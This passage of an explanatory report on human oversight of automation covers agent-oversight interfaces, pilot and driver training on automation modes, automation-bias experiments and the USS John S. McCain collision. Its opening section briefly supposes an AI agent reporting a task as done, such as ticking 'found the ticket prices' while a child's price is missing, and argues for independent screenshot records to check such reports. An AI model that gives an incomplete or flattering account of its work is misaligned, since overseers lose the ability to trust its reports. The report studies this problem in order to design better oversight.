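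Mittal and colleagues conclude that interfaces should organise oversight around the user's mandate, meaning the user's expectations of how the agent should do the work. Before a task starts, the agent could do a dry run so that the user can catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. During the task, the display could group actions under the goals they serve and highlight changes to the agreed terms, instead of asking the user about one command at a time. Afterwards, the user could check the result against screenshots or a short video replay recorded by the system, without relying on the agent's report.

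Mittal and colleagues did not test these proposals. In the closest existing test, the Magentic-UI study, the linked specification also set the result beside the user's request, and people caught no more mistakes with it. An independent record may work better because it could contradict the agent, whereas that specification repeated the agent's own account of which requirements it had met. In the aquarium task, a tick beside "found the ticket prices" would have reassured the user, while a screenshot of the price page could have shown that the child's price was missing. The user would still have to look at the screenshot and notice the gap, just as the programmers had to recognise the defect in their own test results.

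## Teaching operators how the automation works

Users need some knowledge of the automation to interpret even a good display. A pilot who reads the name of a mode has to remember what the aircraft does in that mode, and a driver who sees an icon turn white has to know what has stopped working. Training can cover the automation's purpose, its modes and the conditions that cause it to switch between them, its limits, and the signs that a limit is near.

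Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, trained drivers to use systems modelled on those of a 2023 Hyundai Elantra. For the car's lane-keeping assistance, a complete lesson might look like this:

| What to teach | Lane-keeping assistance in the Elantra |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Steers the car back when it drifts towards a lane line, but does not hold it in the middle of the lane |
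| Modes and what changes them | Ready (white icon) or active (green icon). It needs a speed of 40 to 110 mph and visible lines on both sides, and it stops while the turn signal is on |
| Limits | Fog, faded lines, and snow or dirt covering the lines |
| Signs that a limit is near | Lines getting fainter, a vehicle ahead hiding a line, speed falling towards 40 mph |

The signs are probably the hardest part to learn from a manual, because the driver has to notice them on the road while doing something else.

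### Button sequences and the logic behind them

Instructors can teach operators which buttons to press for each task or how the automation decides what to do. Button sequences are quicker to teach, and an examiner can easily check them. Mauro and colleagues describe airline training that deals with complex automation by teaching pilots a limited set of procedures and telling them to use only those. However, the same procedure can have different results.

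Suppose a controller assigns a new runway as an aircraft nears its approach. The pilot enters the change correctly, but the aircraft flies straight on. Approach routes are usually defined backwards from the runway, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the flight computer may respond by holding the last heading. The same entry would have left no gap if the pilot had made it before reaching a point shared by both approaches. A pilot who knows only the procedure will find that it works only some of the time.

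Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about each mode:

- what it controls, such as pitch or thrust
- where it gets its data about the aircraft
- what target it is pursuing, and where that target came from
- what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to reach it

The last of these would have prepared the pilot for the runway change. None of them requires knowledge of the engineering. Heymann and Degani's reduction procedure can help identify which modes a pilot needs to tell apart.

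### What pilots can explain and what surprises them

Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire gives some idea of how well existing training teaches this logic. Of their 202 airline pilots, 178 gave usable answers. All 178 explained the take-off event below, and half explained each of the other events.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
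| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% | It met the beam too fast or at too steep an angle |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% | The autopilot was already capturing the earlier altitude and did not respond to the new one |
| Did not turn when the pilot selected a heading just after take-off | 48% | The autopilot does not turn until it reaches a certain height |
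| Did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% | The change left a gap in the route |
| Missed the altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | 21% | Whether it can meet them depends on its position, height and speed, and pilots cannot see the computer's calculation |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but those figures are numbers of pilots.)

Pilots did best on the event that could also happen in manual flight, where approaching the beam too fast also makes the aircraft overshoot it. They did worst where they needed to know how the flight computer stores and uses a route. Experience made no clear difference, although the captains had flown automated aircraft for about 9,400 hours on average and the first officers for about 2,100. Where pilots had learned about automation didn't matter either. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation.

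Mauro and colleagues' results support their conclusion that current training does not reliably produce a deep understanding. But their case for teaching the logic is an inference, because they did not compare pilots taught in different ways.

Incident reports show when pilots need this knowledge. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the reports that US airline crews sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012 and found 234 automation surprises. In 64 percent of them, the aircraft's speed, height or course had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half came during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest.

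Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. The trigger involved a pilot's mistake in operating the automation in 140 of these (66 percent), and in 73 of the 140 the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instruction. These figures suggest that pilots need to understand the automation well enough to reprogram it in a hurry. They do not show how often surprises happen, because crews choose which incidents to report.

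Trippe and Mauro recommended the same four topics for each mode, but warned that this knowledge is only a framework. Pilots also have to know where to find the current information, look at it, interpret it correctly and combine it with what they know. They recommended better training, displays that predict the flight path, and fewer troublesome instructions from controllers. The problem seems to persist. Lutat (2024) wrote in *Don’t Let the Autoflight Bring You Down* that NASA's reports show many pilots still trying to work out the automation in flight.

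### What people learn from long use

Airlines might reasonably expect pilots to learn on the job what training leaves out. In *Measuring Change in Pilots’ Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, Hutchins (2007) studied what pilots learn there by following 15 who were moving to the Airbus A320. He interviewed them during training and up to three times over the next 18 months, then analysed how often they used 22 terms for the automation and which terms they used together.

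The pilots first mastered the selected modes, in which they set each target themselves on a panel. Managed modes, which take their targets from the programmed route, came later. In the managed descent mode, the computer plans a path that meets the altitude limits and gives the right speeds with the engines at idle. Hutchins found that pilots still had not fully grasped this mode after 18 months. Word counts are an indirect measure of understanding, and only seven pilots gave the last interview. But the result agrees with the questionnaire, in which the programmed descent was the event pilots explained least well. According to UC San Diego, where Hutchins worked, the project team later worked with Airbus and an airline to redesign the computer-based lesson on managed descent.

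Drivers also learn from using the automation. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) describes a study of 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They took a knowledge test six times over six months. Their scores improved, mainly because they learned more about the system's limits. By the end they knew more than drivers in an earlier study who had received minimal training, but less than drivers who had received thorough training.

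Drivers who knew a lot improved, but those who knew little did not, and some got worse. Some of the less knowledgeable drivers were also highly confident, so they had little reason to look anything up.

After six months, the owners drove in a simulator through situations that could exceed the system's abilities. Their knowledge scores did not predict how well they responded, though the sample was small. As a group, they fell between the thoroughly trained and minimally trained drivers in both knowledge and driving performance. The group comparison supports a link between knowledge and performance, but the groups came from different studies.

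### Early experiments with drivers

Research on driver training has mostly compared ways of delivering similar information. In one study cited in Zhang and colleagues' review, Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) found that practising with a collision warning system in a simulator led to better understanding and safer behaviour than reading a manual. In another, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) found that teaching drivers about their responsibilities improved knowledge and intentions as much as teaching them the system's limits.

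In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kind of information found in an owner's manual helps drivers decide when to intervene. Half of their 28 participants read about what a partially automated car could and could not do, and the other half received no information. All participants then sat in a simulator, watched videos of city driving and pressed a button whenever they thought the car could no longer handle the situation. The information did not seem to help them decide correctly. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggested that drivers may need in-car support suited to the situation.

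### Two experiments on training content and method

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They taught drivers about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and partial automation, which combines cruise control with lane centring.

The first experiment split 60 drivers into three groups of 20. Everyone watched a video about what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, what the icons mean and where the systems are unreliable. One group received nothing more. The second group's video also covered overtrust, loss of awareness and false assumptions about what drivers can safely do while the car helps. The third group got feedback on the knowledge test they took before the video, including the correct answers and a discussion of their mistakes.

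Averaged over the three systems, scores rose by 19 percentage points with feedback and by 11 points in each of the other two groups. The type of training accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in these gains, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis (η² = 0.07, p = 0.003). However, the test after the video repeated the earlier questions, so the feedback group had already been told the answers. Most of their advantage was on cruise control, where they had also started with the lowest score.

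The drivers then used the systems in a simulator. Six of the eight scored situations involved a system limit, such as fog, a dark tunnel or a sharp bend. Drivers had to switch the system off when they thought it had reached a limit, or slow down themselves when the speed limit dropped. In the other two situations, they were supposed to leave the system on.

The groups made the right decision 68 to 72 percent of the time, with no significant difference between them. While 98 percent of people responded correctly to heavy traffic, only 48 percent did for faded lane lines and 43 percent for the tunnel. People also made the opposite mistake, with 42 percent making the wrong decision on a moderate motorway bend that the partial automation could handle.

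Reaction times did not differ between the groups either, but drivers who had learned about overtrust and awareness held a steadier position in their lane than those who had received feedback. The standard deviation of their lane position was 1.17 feet, compared with 1.46 feet for the feedback group. The lesson may have made them more cautious, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but nobody had measured their steering before the training.

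The second experiment compared teaching methods using 60 new drivers in four groups of 15. Two groups learned from a video, and two learned in the Elantra on a test track with a sharp bend and a mock work zone. In each setting, one group only watched. The other video group practised by answering questions about video clips, and the other track group practised by driving the car. The table averages the knowledge scores for the three systems and combines decisions from nine simulated situations.

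| Training | Score before | Score after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, watching | 71% | 85% | 96 of 135 (71%) |
| Video, answering questions | 76% | 89% | 94 of 135 (70%) |
| Car, watching | 79% | 93% | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Car, driving | 74% | 89% | 92 of 135 (68%) |

Zhang and colleagues report that training in the car increased knowledge more than video did (η² = 0.03, p = 0.027), but the advantage is small and depends on adjusting for starting scores. Before adjustment, scores rose by about 14 points with either method. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups trained in the car started with higher scores and so had less room to improve.

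Neither the setting (p = 0.59) nor practice (p = 0.79) clearly affected decisions. Of the 28 collisions in 540 trials, 12 happened on a sharp bend with cruise control on. The training had covered this limit, and half the drivers had met a sharp bend on the test track. Even so, 18 of the 30 drivers trained in the car made the right decision there, compared with 19 of the 30 trained by video.

### Why the decisions did not improve

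Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the training may have improved everyone's decisions. The results show only that no version improved them significantly more than another. Boelhouwer and colleagues included an untrained group and found no benefit from training, but they tested only written information and had just 14 people in each group.

The groups could also have been too small to show a difference between types of training. In the second experiment, drivers trained in the car made 182 correct decisions out of 270, compared with 190 out of 270 for those trained by video. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points worse to 5 points better for training in the car. The true interval is wider because each driver made nine decisions. Training in the car could have a modest benefit over video, but a large one is unlikely.

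Some of the decisions were also a poor measure of safety. In the first experiment, the systems kept working even where drivers had learned not to rely on them. A few participants said they had left a system on because they saw nothing wrong. This counted as a mistake, although a driver who is watching the road and ready to steer may be safe. On a real road, drivers can also steer without first switching off lane-keeping assistance.

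This objection does not explain the collisions, or the drivers' failure to spot some limits. After training in the second experiment, drivers scored about 90 percent on the test about lane keeping, yet only 10 of 60 made the right decision when a vehicle ahead hid a lane line. The test questions named the condition that mattered, but in the simulator drivers had to notice it and recall what they knew. Three pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study also failed to apply what they knew about the autothrottle.

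Making the right decision does not guarantee acting in time. In the second experiment, the cruise control failed in heavy traffic. Of the 60 drivers, 54 made the right decision, but there were eight collisions, so some who decided correctly must have acted too late.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since drivers used the simulator soon after their training. But a single session may be too short for drivers to learn to act quickly on what they were taught. Zhang and colleagues recommend training people to recognise subtle changes on the road, and this training might also include practice with failures.

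### Getting drivers to use the training

Unlike pilots, most drivers do not have to attend training. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which fewer than half of early owners had consulted the manual about these systems. Training at a dealership misses many people who buy used cars or borrow someone else's. In the paper's focus groups, owners said they had learned mainly by trial and error and did not want a demonstration from dealership staff.

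Greatbatch and colleagues, most of them at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, tested whether drivers would choose to use training offered in the car. They told 61 people with little or no experience of partial automation that they would be evaluating a prototype electric car, and asked them to use its automation on a 107-mile drive. Thirty drivers could watch a training video, which played only while the car was parked. The other 31 were offered six short spoken messages on quiet stretches of road. Everyone also had a small booklet.

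Of the drivers offered the spoken messages, 87 percent said they had used them, compared with 63 percent for the video and 56 percent for the booklet. Recordings showed that 23 of the 31 drivers offered the messages had played all six. But only the messages came with a spoken invitation, which may have attracted drivers more than the format did. If the booklet is included, 94 percent of the message group used some form of training, compared with 83 percent of the video group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

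On the outward journey, drivers offered the messages had the automation on 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those offered the video. Drivers who use the automation more do not necessarily use it better, and the researchers did not test what anyone had learned. They also chose the route and the message locations for safety, which a carmaker could not do for every journey.

Another option is to require drivers to pass a test on using the automation. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in traffic to help licensing organisations develop guidelines for such tests (*How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*).

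### When an update changes the system

Carmakers can change a car's software after the sale, so a driver's knowledge of a system can become outdated even if it was correct at first. If an update raises the minimum speed for lane-keeping assistance from 40 to 45 mph, a driver who learned the old limit will expect help at 42 mph and not get it. If the update instead lowers the limit to 35 mph, the driver will probably get help they did not expect. An update that changes what happens when the driver steers or brakes could be more confusing, because it affects actions that have become habits.

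Long experience may make this worse, since drivers who have seen a system behave the same way hundreds of times have little reason to check whether it still does. The car could explain the change the next time someone switches the system on, using short messages like those in the Virginia Tech study. It would have to do this for every driver, not just the owner who accepted the update. The message should describe what the driver will notice, such as "lane keeping now starts at 45 mph", because drivers can't tell from a version number how the car will behave.

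Telling drivers what an update has changed is harder when it replaces a machine-learned controller. Engineers can list the speed limits they have changed, but they may not know every situation in which a retrained network will behave differently. Zhang et al. and Greatbatch et al. tested training only on systems that stayed the same, so their results do not show how well drivers would replace an old mental model with a new one.

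## Practising with automation that fails

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, drivers who had just learned the limits of lane-keeping assistance still failed to notice some of them in the simulator. Instructors can also let people practise with automation that fails, so that they see what a failure looks like and what happens if they overlook it.

Experience can undermine a spoken warning. Even if operators are told that an aid is imperfect, seeing it make 20 correct diagnoses makes checking seem pointless. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe this as a feedback loop. Correct advice increases trust, and people who trust an aid check it less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, so they check even less. Seeing a failure has the opposite effect, and Reichenbach and colleagues expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

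### The Berlin life-support task

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested how seeing automation fail affects operators, using the simulated spacecraft from the experiment on three degrees of automation. In this version, the aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the repair steps, which the operator carries out. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is correct. The operator also has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

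Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then appear for 10 seconds. The computer logs every click. Researchers use the clicks made when there is no alarm to measure how closely the operator watches for faults that the aid might miss. After an alarm, they calculate the proportion of the readings needed to verify the diagnosis that the operator opens before ordering the repair. Someone who opens three of five scores 0.6.

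In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used this task with 24 engineering students, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to handle faults without the aid, then practised with it on ten faults in a second session. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

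For half the students, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten practice faults. For the other half, it missed two but diagnosed the rest correctly. The experimenters gave feedback after each 20-minute practice period, so these students knew about both misses.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults, gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th and handled the others correctly.

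| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made a large difference at the first miss, but the groups were small, and the percentages probably represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second miss, the groups no longer differed. The students who had only heard the warning had by then experienced one miss, which seems to have taught them what the others had learned in practice.

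### Protection against one kind of failure

The practice did not make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked these equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, and about three-quarters of all students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. By then, the aid had missed two faults in both groups, so the final error is a poor test of the difference between them. But it does show that many people will still accept an aid's wrong diagnosis after it has missed faults.

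Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. Habitual checking therefore seems to protect people, but not completely, because a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

In an earlier companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), some students practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check the system more closely when there was no alarm.

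Bahner and colleagues (2008) concluded that practising with automation that fails reduces overreliance only on the function that failed. People seem to form separate expectations about an aid's alarms and its diagnoses, even though both come from the same device. In contrast, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spreads from one function to another. The 2008 experiment had only 23 students, so it could also have missed a modest effect on how carefully they checked diagnoses.

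If the effect is this specific, a course has to include failures of every important function. A pilot who has practised with an autopilot that disconnects may be no better prepared for one that stays on and flies to the wrong altitude. But the specificity is also useful, because an operator who has seen an alarm fail has no reason to reject diagnoses that are usually right.

### How long one failure keeps people careful

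Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether a long run of correct advice would undo the effect of a failure. Their 88 engineering students used a more automated aid, which carried out the repair itself once they confirmed its diagnosis. They had all passed a test of handling faults by hand and heard the usual warning. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many followed this last diagnosis.

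| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were significantly less likely to follow a second one. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference. However, almost all the benefit came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one student. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit wears off, but they are also only weak evidence that it lasts two hours.

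Records of what the students checked suggest a more lasting effect. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and this difference persisted throughout. Trust among the students who saw the failure fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking even as their trust returned, so an instructor who asked only about trust would have missed the effect on checking.

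As soon as students accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen. Six of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he could not clearly explain why he had still followed the aid.

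These answers support the suspicion from the earlier life-support experiment that some students looked at readings without taking them in. Practice that rewards trainees for opening the right displays would not correct this. Instructors could also ask trainees what a reading shows and whether it fits the diagnosis.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, published in the same year as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's experiment, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two papers seem to contradict each other, which is surprising because Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both.

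In the Berlin experiments, many students made errors after an explicit warning, which is consistent with the review's conclusion about instructions. The results also fit its conclusion about training if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students followed a second wrong diagnosis after seeing the first, and practice with missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more. But practice with failures reduced both omission and commission errors when it involved the function that later failed, which is evidence against the stronger reading that training makes no difference.

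The size of the benefit in real work is uncertain. Manzey and colleagues report that the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis was 21 percent in one of the earlier Berlin experiments and 75 percent in another, although the tasks were similar. All these participants were novices who faced the critical failure on the same day they practised with the aid. The review found automation bias in experts and in teams as well, so neither experience nor a second crew member reliably prevents it.

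### Failures in a simulated car

A recent driving experiment gives less reason to think that failures make people watch automation more closely for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car steered and controlled its speed on a motorway, and drivers could watch online videos but remained responsible for safety. On the last of three drives, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half late.

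Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. In this experiment, trust fell by 31 percent after an early failure and by 35 percent after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are too variable to rule out a real effect. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the reported figures ranges from late failures reducing trust by about 12 percentage points less than early ones to reducing it by 19 points more. All the drivers had also felt smaller swerves on their second drive, so even the early failure was not their first sign of trouble.

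Drivers who experienced the early failures began to regain trust within 10 seconds of the second failure ending, and their trust recovered over the rest of the drive. They watched the road more when the car failed, but soon went back to their videos. By the end, they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

The Berlin students, by contrast, kept checking after a failure. They had been told to check and had practised doing so, whereas Ebinger and colleagues deliberately told drivers nothing about the car's limits. A strong swerve is also easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis, so drivers may have expected to notice another one without watching for it. People may therefore learn less from experiencing a failure by chance than from an exercise that shows them how to detect the next one.

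### Unpredictable practice for pilots

The failures in the Berlin experiments came without notice, but pilots often practise emergencies they know are coming, because regulators require standardised tests and airlines may train for them in the same predictable way. Landman, Groen and colleagues tested whether pilots recover less well from a stall when it surprises them (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017). Montague, describing this line of research for Delft University of Technology, reports that surprise makes it much harder to carry out procedures correctly.

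*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) compared predictable with unpredictable practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that most of them rarely flew. If one engine loses power, the aircraft rolls and turns towards that side. Pilots can counter this with the controls, but below about 80 knots the controls are too weak if the working engine is at high power. Adding power then makes the roll worse.

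Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, which took about 30 minutes of flying. Ten pilots knew what would fail and practised the same type of failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They faced the failures in mixed order, with varied timing, wind and affected engine. After the first run of each pair, the instructor told them what had failed and how to respond.

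In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each problem but not with both together, and had not practised landing in that condition.

| | Predictable practice | Unpredictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
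| Average power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group added power when the controls stopped working, which made the problem worse. The groups took about the same time to identify the engine failure, so they differed in what they did next. The unpredictable group also found the events easier to understand, and seems to have better foreseen what would happen as the aircraft slowed for landing.

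In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and the groups did about equally well. As in Berlin, practice prepared people for a particular kind of problem, although here it also helped them with a new combination of failures. It does not seem to have made them better at handling surprises in general.

Landman's team tested only ten pilots in each group, and did so soon after the practice, so the results do not show how long the benefit lasts. The failures also involved an engine and a rudder, not automation. Instructors could still apply this idea to an autopilot by having it change mode unexpectedly at different points in different flights, without announcing which flights would include a change.

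### Keeping manual skill

After operators notice a failure, they may have to do the automation's work themselves, with skills that have faded. To keep these skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where this is impossible, giving them practice on a simulator.

In the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only students' skill at handling the system declined, and only among those whose aid had handled it for them. Practice by hand may therefore matter most for tasks that the automation does completely.

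Those students also became less thorough at checking the most complex diagnoses. To verify these, they had to operate the system and see how it responded, but they often skipped this step. Their aid normally operated the system for them, so people who stop operating a system themselves may also stop testing it to find out what is wrong.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people took longer to make planning decisions when they returned to manual work after using an automated aid. Those whose only task had been to approve an expert system's decisions slowed the most. Manzey and colleagues warned that their results may underestimate the loss of skill, because these experiments lasted hours, while skill in real jobs fades over months or years.

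The Delft experiment shows that practice by hand does not prepare people for everything. Pilots landed in a crosswind with a fixed rudder, both before and after their training. Both groups made fewer control corrections the second time, and neither improved significantly more than the other. Predictable practice was about as good as the other group's training for basic handling, but it left most pilots unprepared for the combined failure.

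### The risk of teaching disuse

Practising with automation that fails could also make people reject automation that is usually right. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults, a far higher rate than anyone would accept in a real alarm. Trainees who expect automation at work to fail as often may make unnecessary checks or ignore good advice.

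People can perform worse without an imperfect aid than with one. In an experiment described in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people without an aid responded correctly about 84 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people whose aid was right in 88 percent of events. But on the six events where the aid was wrong, people without it were right 97 percent of the time.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how errors affect people's willingness to use a tool. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The rules made it best to bid exactly what a chance was worth, which would be $0.45 if the tool succeeded 90 percent of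 the time.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a chance at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors lowered bids by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20 cents, so people did not overreact to additional errors. They bid far too little for the most reliable tool, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write good instructions for it. Since everyone saw at least one error, the experiment cannot show whether the first error put them off.

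Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, because errors on easy diagrams would be more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This offers some reassurance to instructors who want to show trainees automation failing at an easy task, although people may react differently when they are responsible for a plant or an aircraft.

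Even a small increase in disuse, meaning the rejection of correct advice, can cancel the benefit of failure practice. Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, and practice makes people 16 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, as it did in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's experiment. Practice then prevents 16 errors. If it also makes people reject an extra 0.2 percent of the 9,900 correct recommendations, it adds about 20. Practice may still be worthwhile if following wrong advice can kill someone while rejecting correct advice causes a delay of only a few minutes.

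In that experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had seen an early failure checked more readings without taking significantly longer to decide. This suggests that people can become more careful without becoming much slower. To discourage disuse, instructors can tell trainees how often the real system fails, include plenty of cases where the automation is right, and count rejecting good advice as an error too.

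## How the three methods depend on one another

Instructors can prepare operators only for the system designers have built. By the time a course begins, the designers have decided what the operator does and what the screens show, so training has to cover whatever those decisions left unclear.

### The order of design

Designers first divide the work, then design an interface for that division, and then decide what to teach. Each decision partly determines the next. For example, if a ship's crew can steer from five stations, every station has to show which one has control, which is unnecessary on a ship with a single wheel. The crew also has to learn whatever the display leaves out, such as how to move control from one station to another.

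A poor interface can also increase the training people need. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives an example in *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard. An early version of a system for air traffic controllers had a full service and an emergency service, each with its own way of using the mouse and its own status codes. Controllers would have had to learn both, and would probably have used the less familiar one in an emergency. A team of human factors specialists recommended giving the two services the same codes and commands so that controllers would have less to learn.

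If instructors cannot explain a mode in the time they have, or no display makes it clear, designers may have to change the automation itself, for example by keeping the MD-88's autopilot armed during capture.

Some divisions of authority even let people recover before they understand what has gone wrong. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan. The copilot had accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots, still trying to land, pushed it down. They could not work out why the aircraft was resisting them, and at that time pushing on the controls did not override the autopilot. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. If a firm push had disconnected the autopilot, the crew might have regained control before working out which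 mode was engaged.

### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that the destroyer's steering and propulsion system, dating from 2016, let the crew steer from five stations. The steps and permissions needed to move control between stations depended on the mode. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without permission from the station that had it.

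The captain saw that the sailor at the helm was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered another sailor, at a station called the lee helm, to take over the speed. This change in function allocation was meant to reduce the first sailor's workload.

| Local time | On the destroyer |
|---|---|
| 4:36 | The captain orders backup manual mode. The helmsman controls both steering and speed |
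| 5:20 | The crew starts to move control of the speed to the lee helm |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The ship is turning left, and the tanker is less than 0.3 nautical miles away on that side |
| 5:22 | The captain orders the speed cut from 20 knots to 10 |
| 5:23 | A station at the stern has the steering. About 15 seconds later the helmsman takes it back, and soon afterwards the stern station takes it again and turns the rudder 33 degrees left |
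| 5:24 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side |

The steering had not failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose findings PassageMaker reprinted, concluded that a sailor transferring thrust control to the lee helm had unintentionally transferred steering there too. The two throttles were not linked, so the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned faster towards the tanker. The rudder's final movement to the left delayed the crew's attempt to turn away. Singapore's investigators describe that movement as a steering test, while the NTSB calls it inadvertent.

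The NTSB found that the design of the touchscreens made the crew's errors more likely, that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and that training had not ensured that the crew could do it. According to the Singapore report, several sailors were on temporary assignment from a ship with different steering controls. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's explanation that an operator who cannot feel a mechanical control move, or see its position, can miss important feedback.

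Riviera's headline is stronger than the investigators' conclusions. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which resulted in insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode among the contributing factors, but not the touchscreens. The NTSB also found that the crew was acutely fatigued, that changing the controls so close to other ships had increased the risk, and that nobody had warned nearby vessels by radio.

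The investigators' findings suggest how each of the three methods could have interrupted the events that led to the collision, though the investigators did not rank them. If the helmsman had had to accept any transfer of the steering, the lee helm could not have taken it unnoticed, whatever the crew knew about the system. The drawback is that a backup mode presumably has to work when one station is damaged or empty. The crew could have found the "lost" control within seconds if the interface had clearly shown which station was steering. Without either safeguard, the crew had to rely on training. The NTSB concluded that pressing an emergency override button would have restored the steering and probably avoided the collision. Training could therefore have made up for the design, but only if a tired crew had remembered the button in under three minutes.

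### Asiana flight 214

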